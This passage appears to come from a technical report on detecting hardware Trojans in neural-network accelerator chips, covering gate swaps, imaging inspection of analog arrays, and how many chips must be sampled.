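The overhead might be higher in some accelerators than in the processor on which it was measured. One of the identical pairs is XOR and XNOR. Binarized networks use XNOR for multiplication, and replacing an XNOR gate with an XOR reverses the sign of the product. A digital accelerator that would otherwise build thousands of multipliers from these library cells would have to build them from other gates.

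### Inspecting an analog accelerator

Yang, Knechtel, Puschner and Dorschel all worked with digital circuits, so the claims here about analog accelerators are inferences. The digital control logic around an array is the easiest part to protect because it uses standard cells, so the published methods should apply directly.

The array's repeated columns help an inspector find Trojans. The chip that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured has 160 physical columns, more than three times the 50 examples that Dorschel and colleagues used for each cell type. Software could average images of the columns and flag any column that differs, even without a detailed layout. If an attacker makes the same change in every column, as Raptis and colleagues describe for cores, only a comparison with a trusted layout would reveal the Trojan. If the provider put the Trojan into the layout, as in the attack on a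 single spiking neuron, the chip matches the layout and imaging won't reveal the change.

The pattern of contacts also reveals less about an analog circuit than about a digital one. If an attacker makes a neuron's capacitor 10% smaller, the neuron fires 10% early, but its contacts can stay where they are. The software would also have to measure the shapes of capacitors and transistors. Even then, it would miss a change in doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. Special imaging can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. Electrical calibration may be more practical, because a chip that corrects its own column errors could also report unusually large corrections.

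Imaging time should not be an obstacle for a single array. Imaging the 28-nanometre chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, the Ulm array, which covers 0.065 square millimetres, would take less than two and a half hours, and an accelerator of 10 square millimetres would take almost 16 days.

Sampling is a bigger problem, because the chips that go into products are never the ones under the microscope. One sample is enough only if every chip carries the Trojan and the method can see it. If a fraction f of the chips is infected, the chance that n randomly chosen samples include at least one of them is

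P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of chips carry the Trojan, a sample of one chip has a 5% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% requires sampling 59 chips. Imaging all 59 at 36 hours each would occupy a microscope for nearly three months.

A mask often holds several copies of a chip, and an attacker could alter only one. A buyer who receives whole wafers can cover this case by sampling one chip from each mask position, which takes 20 samples if the mask holds 20 copies. The factory could still use a second set of masks for a single batch, so the buyer would have to sample every batch or rely on tests that each chip can run in the field.
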